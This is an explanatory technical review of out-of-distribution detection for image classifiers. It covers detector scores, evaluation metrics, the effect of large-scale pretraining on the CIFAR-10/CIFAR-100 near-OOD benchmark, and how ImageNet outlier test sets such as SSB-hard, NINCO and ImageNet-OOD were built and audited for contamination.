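# Near-OOD and adversarial failures of out-of-distribution detection after large-scale pretraining

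## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and returns one of them for every picture, even if none fits. The best-known list comes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that include "sea lion" but not "fur seal". Given a photograph of a fur seal, an ImageNet classifier will still return a label, most likely "sea lion", and perhaps with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and should flag the fur seal, so that a person can look at the picture or the system can decline to answer. Strong detectors still miss fur seals, for reasons explained later.

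Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem with older, related ones. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, regardless of class. Open-set recognition requires labeling inputs from known classes correctly and flagging inputs from unknown ones, and for classifiers it is nearly the same task as OOD detection.

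### What counts as an outlier

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Otherwise it is *out-of-distribution*, or an *outlier*. An image is an outlier if it shows no object from any of the classes. Only the task's list of classes matters, as *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit for CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many fur seals, but a fur seal is still an outlier if the list includes sea lions but not fur seals.

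*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the known classes, which makes them harder to detect than *far-OOD* inputs, which plainly do not. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes such as mammals, flowers and vehicles. For this classifier, photographs of house numbers are far-OOD, while images from CIFAR-10, a related set with ten other classes including cats, horses and trucks, are near-OOD. There is no agreed line between near and far, but the fur seal is an extreme near-OOD case.

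*Semantic shift* is a change from the training data in what an image shows, such as a bicycle when the system has no bicycle class. *Covariate shift* is a change in how the image looks (style, resolution, source) while the category stays the same, such as a familiar street at night. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(x), but not P(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given image. Under semantic shift, the training and test labels don't overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also count adversarial perturbations as covariate shift. These are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to alter a model's output.

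The distinction is not always clear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier with the classes "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an odd-looking member of a known class. They also point out that researchers have used the term "OOD detection" for two different goals. In *new-class detection*, an input is an outlier if its category is not on the classifier's list. In *failure detection*, it is an outlier if the classifier gets it wrong, so a sea lion mistaken for a walrus should be flagged too. The fur seal problem is an example of new-class detection, and "outlier" is used in that sense from here on.

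### From a score to a decision

A detector consists of a score s(x), which assigns one number to each input, and a threshold t. It accepts an input as ID if s(x) is at least t and flags it as OOD otherwise. Developers usually set t using only ID data, for instance so that 95% of ID inputs pass.

Most detectors in this literature are *post-hoc*, meaning they compute the score from an already trained model without changing its weights. The main alternative is *outlier exposure*, in which developers also train the model on some known outliers. Its effect depends on how well those outliers represent the ones that appear later.

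Papers differ on the sign of the score. Some report a distance or an "anomaly score", which is high for outliers. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts a minus sign in front of a score that Ming and colleagues write without one. In every formula below, a higher score means the input is more in-distribution.

Most results are reported as AUROC or FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random ID input scores above a random outlier. An uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

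Suppose four ID images score 9, 8, 7 and 4, and four outliers score 6, 3, 2 and 1. There are 16 ways to pair an ID image with an outlier. The ID image scores higher in every pair except the 4 and the 6, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%. Accepting at least 95% of the ID images means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 4. The outlier that scored 6 then passes too, so the detector misses one outlier in four despite the high AUROC. If the outlier that scored 3 had scored 5 instead, the AUROC would fall to 87.5% and the share of outliers missed would double to one half.

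A detector can have both a high AUROC and a high FPR@95 because the lowest-scoring ID images determine the FPR@95 threshold but have little effect on AUROC. In an extreme case, 94% of ID images score above every outlier and the other 6% score below every outlier. The AUROC is then 94%. But to accept 95% of ID images, the threshold has to fall within the bottom 6%, below every outlier's score, so the detector also accepts every outlier and FPR@95 is 100%.

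With real detectors, two outlier sets can be about equally hard by AUROC but differ in FPR@95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained ImageNet classifier, and reported the best result on each of many outlier sets. The best AUROC was 84.2% on the paper's own set and 83.3% on the older IN1k-OOD, but the best FPR@95 was 65.0% on the first and 48.2% on the second.

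Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common outliers are, but this base rate matters a good deal in practice. If a detector with an FPR@95 of 25% screens 10,000 pictures, 100 of which are outliers, it catches 75 outliers and misses 25. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary pictures, or 495, so only about 13% of its alarms are real. Hendrycks and Gimpel also recommend the area under the precision-recall curve because it responds to the base rate, but later papers mostly report AUROC and FPR@95.

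### Scores from the classifier's outputs

For each class k a classifier computes a raw number called a *logit*, z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of these:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

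Maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on the assumption that a classifier is less sure of its top label on outliers than on in-distribution (ID) inputs. The probabilities can be badly misleading as long as they rank the inputs correctly. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

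MSP runs into trouble when the list of classes is long and some of them look alike. A perfectly ordinary photograph of a husky may split its probability between several similar breeds, and its MSP is then low although nothing about it is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the largest logit, a score they call MaxLogit:

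$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$$

The assumption is that an outlier contains no strong evidence for any class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the change barely raised the average AUROC, from 90.08% with MSP to 90.22%. On Places365, which has 365 scene classes, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The *energy* score adds up the evidence for all classes instead of taking the largest piece. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy so that it is low for familiar inputs, then use its negative as the score:

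$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) This score assumes that an outlier yields little evidence for the known classes taken together. A line of algebra connects the three scores:

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID inputs, so they partly cancel in MSP. Adding the same amount to every logit changes MaxLogit and energy but not MSP. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an outlier, an image of a house number. The two images have nearly equal MSP values, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

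*TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes consistently get larger raw logits than others, even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

None of the three assumptions fits the fur seal. Its flippers and whiskers are strong evidence for "sea lion", so there is no reason to expect the logit to be low.

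### Scores from the features

Just before the logits, the network represents the image as a long list of numbers, its *features*, written φ(x). Images of one class tend to form a cloud in this space, and a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud. The *Mahalanobis distance* does so while allowing for the shape of the clouds. From the training data one computes the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features spread around their class means. The score is

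$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(x), \qquad d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse of Σ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. (Strictly, d_c is a squared distance, and Fort and colleagues also halve it, but neither detail changes the order of the scores.) The method assumes that outliers lie far from every class mean. It also assumes that the features of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all these Gaussians have the same covariance.

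Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied why the score does poorly on near outliers. They took a network trained on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated outliers from ID images. The two groups lay equally far out in all the other directions, and because the distance is a sum over all directions, the contributions from those other directions obscured the difference.

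Their fix is the *relative Mahalanobis distance*. It fits one more Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$s_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = -\min_c \left[\, d_c(x) - d_0(x) \,\right]$$

In directions where a class looks like the training data as a whole, the two distances cancel, leaving only the directions that tell classes apart. Ren and colleagues interpret the result as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the best class explains the image with how well the general pool does. This assumes that an outlier fits no single class much better than it fits the pool. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. On an artificial dataset designed so that only one direction carried information, it raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

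The Mahalanobis distance also performs inconsistently across pretrained networks, with excellent results on some and poor results on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class really were Gaussian, nearly all of them would have about the same length in a space of a thousand or so dimensions, because the squared length concentrates around tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖². In SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes, so the score tracks length. Images with short feature vectors end up close to the class means and pass as ID, whether or not they are. Even a plain black image can pass, because an image with so little content tends to produce small activations and hence short features.

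Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, $\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, and recomputes the means and the covariance from the normalized vectors. This keeps only each vector's direction, so the score now relies on outliers pointing in a different direction from every known class. On NINCO, a set of hand-checked outliers for ImageNet, FPR@95 for SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. In a test on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, where accepting at least a tenth of the images counted as failure, the old score failed on ten kinds and the new one on none. The change lowered the average error on 41 of the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tried. Two of the three exceptions are Vision Transformers whose training recipe already gave feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, which is good evidence that Müller and Hein have found the right cause of the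 old score's failures.

### Scores from class names

A *vision-language model* such as CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text, and both map into the same feature space. To classify, one encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a sea lion" for every class and picks the sentence whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's. The task needs only a list of names and no training images, which is why the literature calls it *zero-shot*. Write cos(x, c) for the cosine similarity between image x and class name c. Ming and colleagues apply a softmax over the class names and call the result *maximum concept matching* (MCM):

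$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\cos(x,c')/\tau}}$$

The score has the form of MSP, with similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. Ming and colleagues mostly use 1, and several later papers use 0.01. The method relies on an outlier being about equally similar to all the class names. This is plausible for a far outlier, but it fails for a fur seal when the class list is like ImageNet's, because a fur seal resembles "sea lion" much more than "toaster".

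MCM has only the known names to go by. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add *negative labels*, names of things an outlier might be. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

$$s_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\cos(x,m)/\tau}}$$

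Here c runs over the known classes and m over the negative labels, typically 10,000 of them. Because the numerator sums over all known classes, an image that matches "husky" and "malamute" about equally well doesn't get a lower score for it, provided both are known classes. To find the negatives, Jiang and colleagues take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, measure how similar each is to the known class names, and keep the least similar. They assume that outliers match these words better than ID images do.

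Negative labels can be too close to the known classes or too far from them. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows an ImageNet image of a daisy whose similarity to "daisy" is 0.319. The negative labels, from a later variant of the method, included "blue-eyed african daisy" (0.348) and "african daisy" (0.342). With τ at 0.01, each extra hundredth of similarity multiplies a label's weight by e, about 2.7, so the score on these three labels alone is roughly 0.03 and the detector wrongly rejects the image. A procedure that keeps only words far from every known class can cause the opposite error on near outliers, because it is liable to discard "fur seal" for being too close to "sea lion". *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also criticizes the heuristic rules for choosing negatives, which miss how words relate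 in meaning.

### Kinds of pretraining

All of these scores depend on the *backbone*, the pretrained network that turns an image into features. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human-assigned labels, usually those of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, and the network learns from tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. The main example is the DINO family, whose recent members DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from 142 million and 1.7 billion images. Image-text pretraining, used by CLIP and its successors, moves each image closer to its own caption in the shared feature space. Some backbones combine methods. EVA02-L, for example, learned first by self-supervision and then from ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K labels.

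To adapt a pretrained backbone to a particular list of classes, developers can *fine-tune* it, which means continuing the training on the new task and adjusting every weight, as Fort and colleagues did with their Vision Transformers. They can also freeze the backbone and train a single linear layer on top, called a *linear probe*, as Rozumnyi and colleagues did with DINOv2 and DINOv3. A probe yields new logits but doesn't change the features, so the Mahalanobis scores are still computed from the pretrained features. Ren and colleagues computed the plain Mahalanobis score for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 on a Vision Transformer pretrained on a large image collection. The AUROC was 67.2% before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 94.4% after it. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help distinguish the classes, which would also explain why using the relative distance instead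 raised the AUROC to 79.9% before fine-tuning but lowered it slightly, to 93.1%, afterward.

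## What did large-scale pretraining change on the older benchmarks?

By early 2021, several methods could separate CIFAR-100 from photographs of house numbers, a far-OOD test, with an AUROC close to 99%. Separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was much harder, and the best published AUROC was about 85%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 96% that year with a fairly simple method. They started with a Vision Transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K images. This type of network cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, without showing it any CIFAR-10 images, and then scored test images by Mahalanobis distance.

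Most of the improvement came from the features. Even MSP reached 92% on the fine-tuned transformer, well above the previous record. Better features also changed which score worked best. On DenseNet, an older convolutional network without large-scale pretraining, *XOOD* (2022) reports 75.9% for MSP and only 60.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on this pair. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance was about four points ahead of MSP. *OODformer* (2021), from about the same time, reports a similar jump in its distance-based score, from 73.7% with a ResNet, another convolutional network, to 96.1% with a transformer.

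An AUROC of 96% still leaves a lot of errors. When Fort and colleagues' detector is set to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution CIFAR-10 images, it also wrongly flags 18.7% of the in-distribution CIFAR-100 images.

### The human estimate

Fort and colleagues tested themselves to get a human score for comparison. In three sessions in April 2021, they went through 3,780 images from the two test sets, 20 at a time, and clicked on the ones that belonged to CIFAR-10. Their average AUROC was 95.9%. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) called this a "human benchmark".

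The human figure is a limited basis for comparison because it comes from a few sessions by the researchers themselves, who don't claim it is the best a person can do. They also had an easier task than the network, because they knew the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and only had to look for those, while a CIFAR-100 detector has 100 known classes and no hint about what the outliers will be. The human task is closer to the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The best transformer scored 98.5% on that test, clearly above the human figure.

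The scoring, on the other hand, probably put the humans at a disadvantage. They could only click an image or leave it alone. With ties counted as half, AUROC is then the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. People who could also say how sure they were would probably get a higher AUROC, because many of their mistakes would be on images they were unsure about. So 96% is only a rough indication that the pair is hard for people too.

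### Pretraining alone was not enough

Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The last two columns give the AUROC against CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (ResNet) | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT R101x3 (larger ResNet) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
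| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer with ResNet front end | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| DINO (self-supervised Vision Transformer) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

BiT (Big Transfer) is a ResNet pretrained on the same data as the transformers. Its smaller version scored 81.7%, below the old record of 85%. The larger version classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain Vision Transformer but was more than five points worse at detecting outliers, so accuracy on the known classes is a poor guide to detection. MLP-Mixer also cuts images into patches, but it lacks the attention that transformers use to relate them. It scored within a fraction of a point of the plain Vision Transformer, which suggests that attention isn't the crucial factor. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps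 some architectures more than others, but they don't establish why.

The last two rows of the table compare pretraining with and without labels. DINO, which uses no labels, was less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the supervised transformer, so Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning a supervised one early for a fairer comparison. At nearly equal accuracy, the supervised network scored 93.1% on detection and DINO scored 88.8%, which still beat the old record. Fort and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to the labels.

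Fine-tuning mattered as well: without it, Ren and colleagues' pretrained transformer scored only 67% by plain Mahalanobis distance.

Fort and colleagues also tested CLIP without any fine-tuning, giving it only class names. With the 100 known names, its AUROC was 69.5%. When they added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as alternatives, it rose to 94.7%. NegLabel later used the same method, except that the negative labels here are the true names of the outliers. Uninformative alternatives didn't help. With outlier labels made by putting "the opposite of" in front of each known name, the AUROC was 61.4%.

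The 94.7% therefore shows what CLIP can do when the kind of outlier is known in advance, which is usually not the case in deployment. The same caution applies to the 98.7% that Fort and colleagues reached by training on a single image from each CIFAR-10 class. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this knowledge can help. They trained six networks on CIFAR-100 from scratch and used examples of outliers to fit a linear detector to each network's features. The average AUROC was 94.5% when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the examples, but 74.7% when they came from a dataset that was not used to fit the detector.

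The gains also differed between fields. Fort and colleagues used a genomics benchmark in which a classifier assigns 250-letter stretches of DNA to ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The outliers come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The problem is realistic because 60–80% of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes. The best earlier AUROC was 66%. A transformer pretrained to fill in masked letters and then trained to classify reached 77%.

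The gain in genomics is 11 points, the same as on the CIFAR pair, but it closed only about a third of the gap to a perfect score, compared with about three-quarters on CIFAR. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because the genomics model was pretrained on unlabeled sequences from the benchmark itself rather than on a large dataset like ImageNet-21K. It's hard to say how much of the remaining gap a larger collection of DNA would have closed.

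### Why the CIFAR pair suited pretrained models

CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 also has animals and vehicles, but everyday words capture most of the differences. To reject a CIFAR-10 horse, a detector has to tell it from CIFAR-100's cattle and camels, a much coarser distinction than the one between a fur seal and a sea lion. A network also learns about broad categories like horses and ships when it is pretrained on a large, varied collection of photographs.

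The images are 32 pixels wide. At that size, a Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches would divide each one into four patches. Researchers therefore enlarge the images to the size the pretrained network expects, commonly 224 pixels, which gives 196 patches. This lets the network use what it learned from larger photographs, but it adds no detail to the images. The test can only contain differences visible at 32 pixels, such as overall shape and color. The thick fur and pointed snout of a fur seal would mostly be lost.

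Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their detector scored as most similar to CIFAR-100. The top two were a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are both CIFAR-100 classes, so accepting these images was correct. Next came cars and trucks that resembled the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100. Many of CIFAR-10's "automobiles" are vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under "bus", and its trucks overlap with CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Fort and colleagues think this overlap limits how well any model can do. *XOOD* excludes the CIFAR pair from its average scores because of the overlap.

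### Scores in 2025 and 2026

For small networks without large-scale pretraining, telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 remains about as hard as before. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports about 78.5% for MSP on a standard small network trained on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang got roughly 70–80% from a wide range of detectors. Many papers still work in this setting. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) follows the widely used OpenOOD benchmark suite, which treats CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD set for CIFAR-100 and supplies a small ResNet to test on.

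Pretrained transformers remain far ahead. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines features from several layers of a pretrained transformer before computing the distance, and reaches 96.5% with an FPR@95 of 19.5%. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave that paper to an AI system that carries out research projects without human help. The system designed a detector that reached 97.5% and cut FPR@95 to 12.6%. The detector scored between 99.9% and 100% on far-OOD sets.

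The biggest change since 2021 is that fine-tuning no longer seems necessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used frozen self-supervised DINOv3 networks and gave its detectors no class labels. One detector fits a single Gaussian to the features of all the ID images and measures a new image's Mahalanobis distance from the center. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the same features and uses it to estimate the slope and curvature of their density around a new image. With the largest DINOv3 network tested, ReSCOPED scored 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, about two points below the fine-tuned transformer of 2021.

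Barkley and colleagues report more detail for the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The single-Gaussian detector scored 86.4%, 92.3% and 97.0% on the small, medium and large versions of DINOv3, and ReSCOPED was within half a point of it at every size. On an older supervised transformer, the two detectors scored 86.9% and 75.9%. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the backbone improves. But newer backbones aren't always better. With the Gaussian detector, the medium-sized DINOv2 scored 95.2%, almost three points more than the medium-sized DINOv3. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, likewise find that Mahalanobis detectors are not reliable on every pretrained network, and that results can shift a lot with the pretraining data and fine-tuning method.

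CLIP still has trouble detecting outliers without their class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a better procedure for choosing negative labels and a CLIP model with smaller patches than the 2021 model. It reaches 84.2%, about ten points less than Fort and colleagues got by supplying the outlier classes' true names, and its FPR@95 is 60.1%.

The pair can therefore still expose a weak detector or an unsuitable backbone. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) also found room for improvement on the wider CIFAR benchmarks, which include other outlier sets. Adding a measure of how an image's features change from layer to layer lowered the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis++ on all 38 pretrained networks they tested, with either CIFAR set as the known classes.

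The pair is much less useful for comparing the best detectors. An ensemble of fine-tuned transformers had already reached 98.0%, slightly above the AI-designed detector's score in 2026, by the time of *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, which also describes an attack on these models. Small differences between such high scores are also hard to trust. When Nam and colleagues' system reran X-Mahalanobis, it got 95.9%, compared with 96.5% in the original paper. That gap is more than half the improvement the system later reported. The test set also contains mislabeled foxes and ambiguous vans, so a lead of about a point is weak evidence that a detector is better at noticing new classes. The harder ImageNet sets leave more room for comparison. The large DINOv3 network that scored 97.0% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes does clearly worse on NINCO and SSB-hard.

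## How were the harder ImageNet test sets built, and how clean are they?

SSB-hard and NINCO both take the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as known, so their outliers should be photographs that show nothing from those classes. This is hard to ensure because the known classes include plates, airliners and hay, which often appear in pictures of something else. *ID contamination* means that an OOD test set includes images showing an object from a known class. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but its score gets worse. The amount of contamination depends on how the test set's builders chose the images, and especially on whether anyone looked at them.

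### Choosing classes by their distance in WordNet

SSB-hard is the hard half of the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which Vaze, Han and colleagues introduced in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) to test for new categories and nothing else. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that most benchmarks leave it unclear what kind of "unseen" image they test. For a model trained on cats and dogs, it could be a bird or random noise.

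ImageNet-21K suits this purpose because its classes are entries in WordNet, which arranges them in a tree. Above "elephant" come "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance d between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other, so two classes with the same parent are two steps apart. Vaze and colleagues started from a version of ImageNet-21K without its smallest classes, which leaves about 11,000, and set aside the 1,000 known ones. For each remaining class u, they added up the distances to all the known classes:

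$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k)$$

They then sorted the classes by this total and picked 1,000 close ones for the hard split and 1,000 distant ones for the easy split, with 50 images per class. The current version of the hard split has 980 classes and 49,000 images.

The total distance measures how close an unknown class is to ImageNet-1K as a whole, not whether it has a close lookalike there. Suppose there are only three known classes. An unknown class at distances 2, 8 and 8 has a total of 18, while one at distances 5, 5 and 5 has a total of 15. The procedure treats the second class as harder, although the first, like the fur seal, has a sibling among the known classes.

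The hard split is harder in practice, though. With a ResNet-50 and MaxLogit, Vaze and colleagues got an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy split and 72.8% on the hard one. When they picked unknown classes at random, going from 1,000 to 10,000 classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The choice of classes therefore matters much more than their number. But choosing classes by closeness in the tree favors broader categories that include the known classes, or narrower versions of them, because setting aside the 1,000 known classes doesn't remove these.

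### An audit of the older sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, drew 400 images from each of eleven outlier sets that researchers were using with ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from the known classes. Such objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, 57.0% of those from Species, a set of living things, and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard. The cleanest set was a selection of plants from iNaturalist, at 2.5%, probably because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes and close-up photographs of plants rarely show much else. Of the 4,400 images checked, only 2,715 were clearly free of known objects.

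Some of this contamination comes from unknown categories that overlap with known ones. If a test set treats "hayfield" as an unknown class, most of the images in that class will show hay, which is a class in ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues also note that ImageNet-O, another of the older sets, includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is a known class, and that Species includes a kind of agaric although "agaric" is a known class. Carefully comparing the two lists of class names would catch most of these cases, and dropping the overlapping classes solves the problem.

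Other contamination comes from known objects that happen to appear in images of an unknown class. "Sky" is a valid unknown class, but some pictures of the sky have a plane in them. A picture of a table knife may also show a plate. Comparing class names can't find these cases, and dropping the whole class would throw away many good images, so someone has to look at each picture.

Some classes also have unrelated names but nearly identical pictures. Yang and colleagues give the example of "basin", an unknown class in one of the older sets, and "lakeside", a known class. The two terms technically mean different things, but many of the photographs could carry either label.

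The audit's percentages have a margin of error, because 400 images are a small sample of a set like SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues also left unclear images out of the percentages. The 41.6% for SSB-hard therefore rests on about 356 images, 148 with a known object and 208 without. The standard error for a share p among n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.416 \times 0.584}{356}} \approx 2.6\%$$

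which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 47%. The 44 or so unclear images add some more uncertainty. If they were all clean, the share would be 37%, and if they were all contaminated, it would be 48%. Whichever way one counts, the problem affects a large part of the set.

### Sets that people checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They first chose classes that don't overlap with any ImageNet-1K category, which excludes cases like the hayfield. Then they inspected every image and removed those with an ImageNet-1K object anywhere in the picture, which excludes cases like the plane and the plate. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the same release includes the synthetic test images on which the plain Mahalanobis score failed. Many of NINCO's images come from existing collections, including Places and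 Species, so even a badly contaminated source can supply good outliers once someone has checked them.

Such thorough checking limited NINCO to 64 classes, with about 92 images each, so one unusually difficult class can affect the overall result. With nearly 6,000 images, the ordinary sampling error is well under one percentage point, but this gives little indication of how the score would change with a different choice of 64 classes.

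Yang and colleagues raise a different concern about NINCO, which is that its images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could respond to covariate shift instead of the new category. To limit this, they built the ImageNet-OOD test set entirely from ImageNet-21K, whose images come from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K's.

They started with the reduced list of classes that Vaze and colleagues used, then removed the known classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed all classes under "organism", because the tree is unreliable there. The class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't place cattle under it, so a rule based on the tree would miss the overlap.

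This left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have meant more than five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues only considered candidates that share a direct parent with a known class. For "microwave", these include "coffee maker" and "oven". This reduced the work to 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. They looked at example images for each pair and picked 1,000 classes that they could reliably tell from the known ones. A viola is a typical problem case because it looks just like a violin unless the two are side by side. The selection took about 20 hours.

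A classifier may learn broader categories than its labels, as in the dog-and-vehicle example, so they then replaced each known class with the broadest category that still separates it from the other known classes, and dropped any candidate that fell inside one of these categories. If "microwave" were the only kitchen appliance in ImageNet-1K, all kitchen appliances would count as known, and they would drop the coffee maker.

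Finally, Yang and colleagues spent six hours checking the 1,000 images whose features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K images, since these were the most likely to cause problems. They found that the class "aqualung" overlaps with the known class "scuba diver", because nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a diver wearing one. The earlier comparison had missed this because it covered only classes with a shared parent in WordNet, where the two are far apart. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

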